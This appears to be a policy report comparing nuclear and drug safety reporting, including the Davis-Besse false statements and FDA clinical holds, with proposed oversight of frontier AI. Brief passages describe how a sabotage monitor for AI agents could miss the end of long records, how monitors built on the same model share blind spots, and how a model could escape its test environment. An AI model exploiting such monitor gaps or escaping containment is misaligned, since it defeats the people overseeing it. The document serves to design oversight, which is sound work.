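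Confidentiality probably makes plants more willing to describe their own mistakes, and the companies have a strong reason to help each other because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. But INPO has no legal power to shut a reactor. It had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Industry pressure was effective only after the NRC acted, when INPO attacked the owner's recovery plan and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

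AI developers have a much more limited version of this. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Unlike INPO, the forum doesn't inspect or grade its members. Its members also compete much more directly than nuclear plants do, so each has more to lose by describing its methods to the others.

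### Proposals for lighter reporting

The NRC probably receives only a few hundred licensee event reports a year, from fewer than 100 reactors, and a few dozen Part 21 reports.

The NRC has reduced reporting before. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports of events with little or no safety significance and extended the deadline for licensee event reports from 30 days to 60. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, asked the NRC to abolish every immediate notice except those for declared emergencies. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) reported that the NRC had agreed to consider the request.

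Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 gave such requests a better chance by directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in Power Magazine). By July 2026 the order had not changed the deadlines for events. In its September proposal, though, the NRC wants to update the reporting of nonemergency events, clarify and update defect reporting, and reduce routine reports and recordkeeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists March 31, 2027 as the date for the final rule. A separate proposal on plant security also covers event notifications (American Nuclear Society, *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*, 2026), and the NRC expects to finish it in January 2027.

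The industry has a decent case for fewer calls. Most events are routine, calls take up staff time while a plant is dealing with a problem, and resident inspectors usually hear about the events anyway. In comments that the NRC summarized in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), industry groups agreed that losing the notices would not hurt their organizations. Several said they learned mainly from licensee event reports, inspection reports, the NRC's warnings to licensees and INPO's database.

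But these are the views of companies that can read INPO's database. Other commenters wanted to keep the notices so that the public stays informed, and for the public a written report two months later is a poor substitute. If the NRC dropped the immediate notices and changed nothing else, it would also get no routine report of some events. The 60-day rule doesn't require a report for a news release, for sending a radioactively contaminated person to hospital, or for a major loss of the equipment that staff need to assess an emergency, unless the event also meets another trigger.

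The NRC is also cutting other sources of information. It has approved changes to its inspection program that reduce safety inspection resources by about 38% and security inspection resources by 50%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The licensing proposal of July 2026 includes an optional quality assurance system under which the NRC could remove some oversight of suppliers, Power Magazine reports. It is reasonable to drop a phone call because an inspector already knows about the event, or to inspect less because plants report promptly, but doing both is harder to justify. A sensible compromise would keep the notices that have no written counterpart and let plants report the most routine shutdowns by the next working day.

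### What an AI defect report would need

Rules that require AI developers to report incidents leave out faults found before they cause a known incident. Suppose a developer buys software that monitors its AI agents for sabotage, and an engineer discovers that the software skips the end of very long records. Nobody knows of any sabotage that it missed, so there is no incident to report. But any other developers using the same software would want to know about the fault.

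A defect rule for AI would first have to define "component". The definition could cover anything a developer relies on to prevent severe harm, such as monitoring software, the controls that stop people from copying a model, and the tests the developer uses to decide whether a model is safe. Like Part 21, it should include services, because outside companies do some of this testing. An AI model would also be a component when a safeguard depends on it, such as when one model checks another's code.

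Defining the fault is harder. The test in Part 21 is whether a part departs from its written requirements. A developer can write requirements for a monitor, such as reading every action and catching 95% of staged attacks, but nobody can yet fully specify how a general-purpose model should behave. A model could therefore be dangerous without departing from any requirement, so the definition should also include any finding that undermines a safety claim the developer has made to its supervisor. For example, if a developer has said that a model can't help people build biological weapons and then learns that its test was too easy, that finding would count.

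The nuclear definition is a good starting point for defining an AI hazard because it depends on lost protection instead of injuries. An AI hazard could be a safeguard failure serious enough that the developer could no longer justify how it uses the model. A working backup might make a fault too minor to report, but only if the backup would not fail for the same reason. For example, two monitors built on the same AI model may well miss the same things.

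Deadlines for AI developers would need to be shorter than Part 21's, since a developer can change its systems many times in 60 days. They should run from the first good reason to suspect a fault, even if no one has written it down. Publication would also have to work differently, because a report of what a monitor misses would help an attacker much more than a report about a badly made relay. The supervisor should warn other users of the monitor privately and publish the report after they have fixed the monitor.

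## Davis-Besse: the corroded reactor head and the false statements about it

The NRC requires licensees to give it accurate information, but it often can't quickly check whether they have. In 2001 FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, gave the NRC false accounts of past reactor inspections while seeking permission to delay a new one. When the plant shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the top of the reactor.

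### How leaking coolant corrodes steel

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. Water under high pressure cools the fuel inside a steel vessel, and boric acid dissolved in the water helps control the nuclear reaction. The vessel's lid, called the head, is made of carbon steel more than six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the equipment that moves the control rods. Stainless steel protects the inside of the head from the acid, but the outside is unprotected because coolant isn't supposed to reach it.

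When coolant leaks through a cracked nozzle, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. But some coolant can stay liquid beneath the crystals, and its acid gets stronger as the water evaporates. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit of how the NRC handled the case, cites a 1987 industry study which found that such acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak that caused the hole at only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the unexplained leakage that the NRC allowed.

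If the head gave way, coolant would pour out of the reactor. Emergency systems would then have to replace it, and if they failed, the core would probably melt.

### The cracks at Oconee and Bulletin 2001-01

In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, whose reactors are similar in design to Davis-Besse's, found small "popcorn" deposits of boric acid around some nozzles. Most of the cracks that caused the deposits ran lengthwise, which the NRC had long considered low-risk. But EPRI, the power industry's research institute, reported that four nozzles had cracks running around the tube. The pressure inside the reactor could blow a nozzle with such a crack out of the head.

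That August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001). The NRC wanted the plants at highest risk to examine every nozzle by December 31, without deposits or insulation blocking the view. A plant that wanted to wait had to justify the delay. The highest-risk plants also had to describe, within 30 days, their inspections over the past four years, including anything that had kept staff from seeing the bare metal.

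The operators of only two high-risk reactors, Davis-Besse and one at the D.C. Cook plant, did not plan to inspect by the deadline. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled Davis-Besse in spring 2002, because shutting the reactor down early would waste fuel and disrupt later refueling schedules. The bulletin was about cracks, but the inspection it called for would probably have exposed the corrosion too.

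### What FirstEnergy wrote and what its staff knew

Staff could inspect the head only by pushing a camera through 18 small openings, and they couldn't see the very top. FirstEnergy had put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of cost.

The federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen* (2010) describes what staff knew about the inspections. After the 1996 inspection, Prasoon Goyal, an engineer, estimated that he had seen 50% to 60% of the head. In 1998 he signed a report that described an uneven layer of boric acid over most of it, with some large lumps. By 2000 the deposits blocked five of the openings. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of cleaning that year, had a crew loosen them with hot water and metal bars, but considerable deposits remained near the top. Siemaszko put a hold on restarting the reactor until they were gone. David Geisen, an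 engineering manager, lifted the hold on the grounds that workers would clean the head before the restart, but they never finished cleaning it.

FirstEnergy first answered the bulletin on September 4, 2001. Siemaszko's draft said staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal doubted this, so Siemaszko changed it to "majority" and later to 90%. The final letter left out the percentage but said that the narrow gap between the head and the insulation did not impede inspection. Goyal signed the internal approval sheet even though he thought the letter exaggerated how thorough the inspections and cleaning had been.

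In October the company sent the NRC a nozzle-by-nozzle table. For Geisen's trial, a government expert compared its claims with the inspection videos:

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy said staff had viewed | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough to meet the bulletin's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

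FirstEnergy had claimed only that staff "viewed" these nozzles, so the last column is a stricter test than the company's own. But even by the company's test, it claimed almost twice as many viewed nozzles for 2000 as the video showed.

FirstEnergy's case for waiting depended on the 1996 figure. The company assumed that the nozzles had been sound in May 1996, so no crack could have started before then. It calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become dangerous, so the plant would be safe until late 2003. If the 1996 inspection had missed some nozzles, a crack could have started earlier, and the calculation could not establish a safe date.

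On October 30 FirstEnergy sent photographs with captions by Geisen, who called the 1996 pictures "representative" of the head. The pictures did not show the largest deposits. He also wrote that staff had verified that one pile of boric acid was not wet, although prosecutors said nobody had checked.

Geisen showed NRC staff some of the inspection videos on November 8. Allen Hiser, who attended for the NRC, testified that Geisen kept fast-forwarding and then said that the 2000 tape was even worse and that he wouldn't bother to show it. Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. Siemaszko met NRC staff six days later to reassure them about the inspections. When Hiser reviewed the tapes during the NRC's investigation in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than the company had led him to expect.

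### The shutdown order and the compromise

The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak before it saw the tapes. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes an internal NRC message of November 8 in which a FirstEnergy vice president acknowledged "a high likelihood" of leaks at Davis-Besse. The plant's operating limits prohibited any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the head. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to enforce that limit, and they could get proof only by shutting the reactor down, which GAO called a Catch-22.

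NRC staff instead drafted a shutdown order on the ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for such orders, so they used guidance on license changes, which listed five safety principles. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, 2002, instead of March 31. It also offered to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and name an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

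The NRC's own risk estimate did not clearly support the delay. The agency estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a failure would damage the core. Together, these added about 1 in 18,500 to the yearly risk of core damage, more than five times the level at which the NRC would generally reject a license change. For the seven extra weeks, the agency recorded a risk of about 1 in 200,000, though the same figures give roughly 1 in 140,000. NRC officials defended the decision by saying that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere.

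GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. FirstEnergy had also supplied the 1-in-370 figure and some of the information behind the other figure, so the estimate wasn't an independent check on the company.

### The cavity

After the shutdown, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found cracked nozzles. In early March 2002, one of the nozzles moved during repairs, and workers discovered a cavity beside it. The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary. Only the stainless steel lining, between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick, was holding back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold the coolant's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and started to crack.

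In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted two to 13 months after February 16, though it cautioned that the cracks and corrosion rates were poorly understood. The head would probably have survived until the original shutdown date, but perhaps with only about two weeks to spare. The greater danger was that workers might have missed the cavity. FirstEnergy had promised to replace the head at the first opportunity, but the plant normally ran for two years between refueling shutdowns.

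### Penalties and trials

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million. In January 2006 FirstEnergy reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, which agreed not to pursue charges if the company kept to the terms. FirstEnergy paid $28 million under the agreement, according to the NRC. The two-year shutdown cost about $640 million in replacement power, repairs and other work, so the penalties added only about 5% to the company's costs.

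A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the response to the bulletin. Goyal and three other employees signed their own deferred prosecution agreements. In October 2007 a jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three counts of concealing facts or making false statements. Geisen's sentence included four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). He also paid a $7,500 fine and could not work in the nuclear industry while on probation. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in a separate trial. *Nuclear Regs, False Statements, and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2010) notes that intent was the deciding issue in that trial too.

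Geisen said he had relied in good faith on what colleagues told him, and the trial judge called it a close case. The appeals court found enough evidence that he knew the statements were false. It also held that the jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth. An NRC licensing board had reached the opposite result in 2009, when it overturned the agency's order banning Geisen from nuclear work. The accuracy rule is easier to enforce than the criminal law because it does not require proof of intent.

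FirstEnergy had fired Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002 for their part in the letters. Yet Siemaszko had tried to stop the restart in 2000 and asked for larger openings in 2001, and Goyal had objected to the drafts.

### What NRC inspectors had seen

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and NRC inspectors at the plant had seen signs of it. Unexplained leakage remained at least twice its historical level after a repair in 1999. FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed it in earlier years. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. NRC inspection reports in 1999 mentioned such problems but called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

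A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown a resident inspector a report with photographs of rust-colored boric acid on the head. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but said he wouldn't have considered them significant at the time. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy said its own staff had recognized each problem but "no collective significance".

Inspectors lacked a reason to connect the clues partly because the NRC had already dismissed the danger. In 1993 it agreed with the industry that workers would notice a leaking nozzle long before it seriously damaged the head, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure. In 1999 it closed the office that analyzed operating experience across plants, and the next year it dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting boric acid corrosion programs.

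The regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants it considered worse. The NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer throughout, so the plant got less attention. In *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, notes that the NRC announced another top rating for the plant the same day in April 2002 that it reported on the corrosion.

The NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported in 2003 that senior regional managers were largely unaware of the repeated boric acid leaks because staff communicated poorly. Collins (2004), replying for the NRC's staff in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, agreed that the agency's programs needed improvement. The NRC had already set up a task force, which made 51 recommendations in September 2002. Senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse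 Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force also found that the NRC had enforced its ban on pressure boundary leaks inconsistently, which may have encouraged the belief that nozzle leaks were not a serious safety issue.

### Whether cost to FirstEnergy influenced the delay

An earlier Inspector General report, from December 2002, found that a desire to limit the financial impact on FirstEnergy had largely driven the decision to allow the delay. The commissioners strongly objected. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003), Chairman Richard Meserve wrote that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". ENR reported that the Inspector General's office stood by its report but denied saying that the NRC gave cost too much weight or sacrificed safety.

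GAO could not settle the dispute. The NRC's guidance required it to document important decisions, but it kept no record of the meeting at which it agreed to the delay. The written assessment it sent FirstEnergy a year later did not fully explain how the plant met the safety principles. Cost may well have influenced the decision, since the agreed date had little technical justification except as a compromise between the two sides. A regulator may legitimately consider cost when the added risk is small, but the NRC was wrong to leave no record showing how it had weighed cost against risk.

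### Deceit by the operator or weak questioning by the regulator

The false letters contributed less to the danger than the trials might suggest. If FirstEnergy had described its inspections honestly, the NRC would probably have made the plant shut down by December 31. Workers would then have found the cavity about seven weeks earlier, when the head had already been corroding for years. Staff concealed how little of the head they had seen, but there is no good evidence that anyone at the company knew about the cavity.

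False records from 2000 may have done more harm. Work orders indicated that workers had cleaned the head before the restart, and the resident inspectors had assumed they would do so. If an inspector had checked, the NRC might have learned of the remaining deposits nearly two years before the cavity was found. It might still have done nothing, given what it then believed about boric acid.

Weak questioning explains the NRC's failures in the years before Oconee better than those in the autumn of 2001. By then the NRC was asking about the right inspections, including what had blocked the view, and it spent three months rejecting FirstEnergy's answers. But it didn't insist on seeing the evidence behind those answers, and it then gave up its order because it lacked proof that only an inspection could provide.

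Tougher penalties might discourage deliberate lies, but they would not have helped an inspector understand a photograph of rust. Publishing the letters would not have exposed the lies either, because the proof was on tapes that FirstEnergy held. NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft audit was unbalanced and ignored how heavily NRC must rely on licensees for accurate information. GAO replied that NRC should not rely on licensees too much.

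A supervisor who receives confidential AI reports should be able to demand the complete records of a safety test, including discarded runs, and choose which parts to examine. Employees who disagree with a report should be able to attach their objections, as Goyal could have done instead of signing. These measures would help even when a developer is honest, since it may not fully understand its own models. When only the developer can produce missing evidence, the law should let the supervisor restrict a model's use until the developer provides it.

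## What drug developers file before a product is sold

The FDA is in a stronger position with a new drug than the NRC was with the Davis-Besse reactor, which was already running when the NRC became concerned about it. A drug's sponsor can't give anyone the first dose until the FDA has had up to 30 days to object.

### The application and the 30-day wait

Suppose a company has tested a new pill for Parkinson's disease only in animals, and files an investigational new drug application (IND) for a first trial in people. Under the rules in the eCFR, the filing must explain why the animal studies suggest a human trial would be reasonably safe, and include full data from the toxicology studies that support this conclusion. The company also describes how it makes the pill and keeps it pure and stable. A protocol for each trial gives the doses, the number of patients, and how doctors will watch for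 harm. The company names the doctors who will run the trial, called investigators, and generally gives them a brochure on the known risks. If any country has taken the drug off the market for safety reasons, the filing must name the country and give the reasons.

The FDA expects more detailed protocols as trials get larger. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests how the body handles the drug and what side effects it causes. A Phase 1 protocol can be an outline, but it must give full detail on anything critical to safety. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients, and Phase 3 can involve several thousand. These later trials need detailed protocols, and the FDA also considers whether the trials could produce good enough evidence for approval.

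The company may start the trial after 30 days if the FDA hasn't objected and an institutional review board, a committee that protects trial participants, has approved it. The FDA can let the company start sooner. Once the IND is in effect, the company can add a trial or raise the dose without waiting another 30 days, as long as it sends the FDA the new protocol and gets the board's approval. If patients are in immediate danger, it can change the protocol and notify the FDA afterwards.

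### Clinical holds

The FDA can stop a trial before or after it starts by issuing a clinical hold, which it can do by phone. It can issue a hold if the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the investigator brochure is misleading. From Phase 2 on, it can also stop a trial whose design clearly can't meet its objectives.

The FDA can also impose a hold because the IND contains too little information to assess the risk, so it doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous. A company that wants to proceed has to supply the missing information. The NRC believed it had no such option at Davis-Besse.

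During a hold, the company can't give the drug to new patients, and existing patients normally stop taking it. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to every issue, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If it misses this deadline, the trial stays on hold until the FDA allows it to proceed.

The FDA has to discuss the problem with the company and try to resolve it before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The FDA said in guidance on the procedure that these discussions resolve most potential holds. The number of holds therefore understates how much the FDA's power to impose them affects trials.

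The FDA can terminate an IND if the filing contains a false statement about something important or omits required information. It usually has to give the company a chance to respond first.

### Reports during a trial

Once people are taking the pill, the company has to report signs of harm. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* sets the deadlines for urgent reports, and a separate section covers the annual report:

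| What the company reports | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | 7 calendar days | The company first receives the information | FDA |
| Another serious and unexpected suspected reaction, an increase in a known one, or a significant risk found in other studies or animal tests | 15 calendar days | The company determines that it must report | FDA and all investigators |
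| Progress of all trials under the IND | Within 60 days of the anniversary | The date the IND took effect | FDA |

A reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company has to treat the tissue death as unexpected.

The 15 days start only when the company decides that an event qualifies, a weakness this rule shares with the banks' 36-hour rule. FDA's *IND Application Reporting*, a summary on its website, instead counts the 15 days from when the company first receives the information. The rule itself uses that starting point only for deaths and life-threatening reactions.

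The company also has to judge whether the drug may have caused the event. The rule requires "evidence to suggest a causal relationship" and gives three examples of such evidence:

- One case can be enough if the event is rare and doctors know that drugs often cause it, such as a severe liver injury.
- One or more cases may be enough if the event is rare among such patients but has no strong link to drugs, such as a ruptured tendon.
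- If the event is common among such patients anyway, the company has to compare groups.

Strokes in the Parkinson's trial would fall under the last example. Many of the patients are old and some would have strokes without the pill, so a single stroke is almost no evidence about the drug. Twelve strokes among 1,000 patients taking the pill and four among 1,000 taking a placebo would be much stronger evidence. But the trial's staff usually don't know who is taking which, so somebody outside the team has to make the comparison.

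The FDA adopted this wording in 2010 because companies were sending it many single cases that the patient's disease could easily explain. Such reports take up reviewers' time and can hide a real pattern. They also go to investigators, who can do little with a report of one stroke at another hospital. The new rule didn't solve the problem. Jarow and colleagues, writing for the FDA's cancer office in 2016, reviewed 160 urgent reports and found only 22 informative. Companies may have kept sending weak reports for the same reason that banks file so many suspicious activity reports.

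The annual report gives some protection against a company that dismisses too many events. It must list every participant who died, with the cause of death, and everyone who dropped out after an adverse event, even if the company doesn't blame the drug. FDA reviewers can look for patterns in these lists that the company missed or explained away. It also helps that a company can send an urgent report without admitting that its drug caused the harm.

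### What the public can see

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FDA will not disclose that an investigational new drug application (IND) exists unless someone has already made it public. A patient who took the drug can get a copy of any safety report about their own case.

The secrecy continues when the company applies to sell the drug. Even if the application is publicly known, the FDA generally can't release data from it before approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the commissioner could still release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data, for instance for a public meeting of outside advisers. After approval, the FDA publishes much of its scientific review but keeps manufacturing methods and other trade secrets confidential.

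In 2001 the FDA proposed a large exception, which would have let it publish safety data and trial protocols from INDs for gene therapy and for transplants of animal tissue into people. The agency reasoned that these treatments could spread infections to the public or accidentally alter genes that patients pass on, and that such risks called for public discussion, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*. FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* reported that the FDA withdrew the proposed rule in 2016. An ordinary drug trial mostly endangers people who agreed to take part, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who never heard of it, so the FDA's reasoning applies quite well to AI.

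Congress has since made much of this secrecy less important. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most trials after Phase 1 on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors generally have to post results within a year of collecting the main data, though they can delay this if the FDA hasn't yet approved the drug. So the public can learn that a company is testing the Parkinson's pill even though the FDA won't confirm that the IND exists.

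Compliance has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked a set of trials and reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only about 41% of them. Anyone can find missing results in a public registry by comparing the list of trials with the list of results, but nobody outside the FDA can check an IND for missing reports.

### The fight over rejection letters

When the FDA decides that it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why, often with advice on fixing the problems. Unlike a bank that receives a critical letter from its examiners, the sponsor can publish the letter, but it usually writes its own summary instead. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a 2026 column by an advocate of publication, cites a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies'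 press releases. The letters contained 687 reasons for refusal, and the press releases reflected only 93 of them.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) noted that all concerned drugs the agency later approved, and that most were already public. The 89 letters the agency released in September were more significant because they concerned applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn by the companies. According to FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency, Act II*, the public had never had access to such letters. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them.

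The policy has been unstable since. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing rejection letters, and the agency paused publication that month. It confirmed the pause only in July, then posted 14 new letters a few days later, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seemed to have stopped again.

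Supporters of publication argue that investors and patients need a reliable account of why a drug failed. The FDA said that companies fail to disclose about 40% of its requests for a new trial. Publication could also help other developers avoid repeating the same mistakes. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar interviewed in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), called refusals "a source of regulatory knowledge".

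Companies object that publishing the letters helps competitors. The petition claimed that one published letter showed rivals how to win approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, told a conference that publishing some letters is "just not legal", because the agency's rules treat the existence of an application as confidential. The FDA has proposed changing that rule and has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. CSPI, a consumer group that favors more openness, also acknowledges in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026) that publishing letters about withdrawn applications may require a new statute.

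Companies also dislike having no chance to check the FDA's redactions before it publishes a rejection letter. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*, Capricor, whose cell therapy the agency had rejected, complained that it got no warning before its letter appeared and that the FDA had misread its data. The petition asked for ten days' notice. Jungman said the FDA had earlier considered letting companies negotiate redactions but lacked the staff, and that an employee who released a trade secret could face criminal charges.

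The evidence of selective disclosure is strong enough to justify publishing the FDA's letters, and giving ten days' notice would be worthwhile to avoid mistakes. Europe's drug regulator already makes companies justify each redaction they want, then decides whether to accept it. An AI supervisor could use the same process when publishing its reasons for pausing a model, but it should have the legal authority to publish before it starts. The FDA began publishing without settling whether it had that authority, and companies still can't be sure what will become public.

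### Matching the stages of a drug to the stages of an AI model

A drug's larger human trials correspond reasonably well to an AI model's internal deployment, and its approval to the model's release. Training mostly resembles the stage before the first human trial, when chemists make a compound and test it in the laboratory. The AI company has little evidence to file at that point, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. But training isn't always as contained as laboratory work. A model that practices using computers during training could do damage if it got out of its test environment.

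The closest AI equivalent to the first human trial is probably the first time a company lets a model do real work on the company's internal systems. By then the company has test results, which are comparable to the animal data. Both kinds of evidence may fail to predict what happens next, since people don't always react as animals do, and a model may behave differently when it has real access.

Internal deployment of an AI model resembles the larger trials because exposure grows and new problems appear. But a trial has a planned number of patients and a comparison group, while an AI developer could go from ten users to thousands of automated agents in a day without writing a protocol. The AI developer can also keep retraining the model, whereas the company testing the Parkinson's pill has to tell the FDA if it significantly changes how it makes the drug.

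The FDA decides whether to approve a drug by weighing its benefits and risks for a particular disease. A general-purpose AI model has no single use against which a regulator could weigh its risks, so an AI regulator would need a different test before a model's public release.

### Proposals that draw on the FDA

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, proposed FDA-style oversight of the most capable general-purpose models, with checks at several stages and the burden of proof on the developer. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), AI Now, an American institute, was more cautious about copying the agency, but stressed that much of the FDA's influence comes from its control over which products reach the market.

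Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar sequence of checks, though he drew mainly on nuclear regulation. Companies would first have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later they might also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to start. Regulators could also decide whether a finished model was safe enough to release. Belfield would choose which models to cover by the amount of computing power used to train them, because officials can know that before training but often can't know what a model will be able to do.

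Recent proposals have focused on release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants mandatory vetting of frontier models and would block the release of any model that fails. He also treats the FDA as a warning, because it can take years to act while AI companies release new models every few months. One of his examples is a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it.

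Sexton also describes what can happen without a settled procedure. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to effectively suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. The rules for clinical holds are better on this point because they list the grounds for a hold and require written reasons.

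The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, includes a power closer to a hold. Licensed private auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model even during development. But as Sexton points out, the bill wouldn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. It also lacks the most distinctive feature of an IND, a fixed period for officials to review the plan before it is carried out.

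### A filing, a short wait and a power to pause

If Congress gave it the power, an AI supervisor could use that part of the FDA's system without ever approving models for release.

An AI developer would file before giving a new frontier model access to the company's code, training systems or other sensitive infrastructure. The filing could closely follow the investigational new drug application (IND). Safety test results would replace the animal data, and an account of how the company trained the model and protects it from theft would replace the manufacturing section. A plan for internal use would replace the protocol, covering what the model may do, how many copies will run, and who or what will monitor them. The developer would also name the people responsible and describe any problems with earlier versions.

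Thirty days is probably too long for AI. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after it first had an early version, so a month's wait would have delayed most of the internal use in that period. Ten working days might be enough if the developer had given notice before training and shared its test plans then. As with an IND, the developer could start using the model if it heard nothing by the deadline. It could make later changes as soon as it had filed them, unless they greatly increased the model's access or removed a safeguard.

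The supervisor could pause the plan if the risk was unreasonable or if the filing didn't contain enough information to judge the risk. It would have to give written reasons within a few days and answer the developer's response by a deadline. Where possible, the pause should cover only the risky use, so researchers could keep testing the model in isolation. The possibility of a pause would give developers a reason to file good evidence early, even though they wouldn't need permission to release anything.

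Treating silence as permission limits the delay a slow regulator can cause, but an understaffed regulator will let plans through unread. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. The FDA can also rely on standard toxicology tests and decades of experience interpreting their results. An AI regulator would have to judge tests that companies are still inventing, and might often have to choose between pausing a model for lack of evidence and accepting the developer's opinion.

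An AI developer could also start early. A drug trial is hard to keep secret because it needs patients, doctors and usually a hospital, and any of the people involved might talk. An AI company can give a model new access in minutes, and only a few employees may know. The supervisor would therefore need the right to inspect access logs to compare the filing date with the date the model started work.

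## Vioxx and Avandia: safety data that regulators or the public did not get

A drug company usually decides how to count and summarize the data it sends the FDA. Merck's painkiller Vioxx and GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia both went on sale in 1999, and researchers later suspected both of causing heart attacks. The company, the FDA and doctors often had access to different information.

### VIGOR and the three missing heart attacks

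Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers because they block an enzyme that protects the stomach lining. Vioxx (rofecoxib) mostly does not block that enzyme. To show the benefit, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients taking Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems but more heart attacks.

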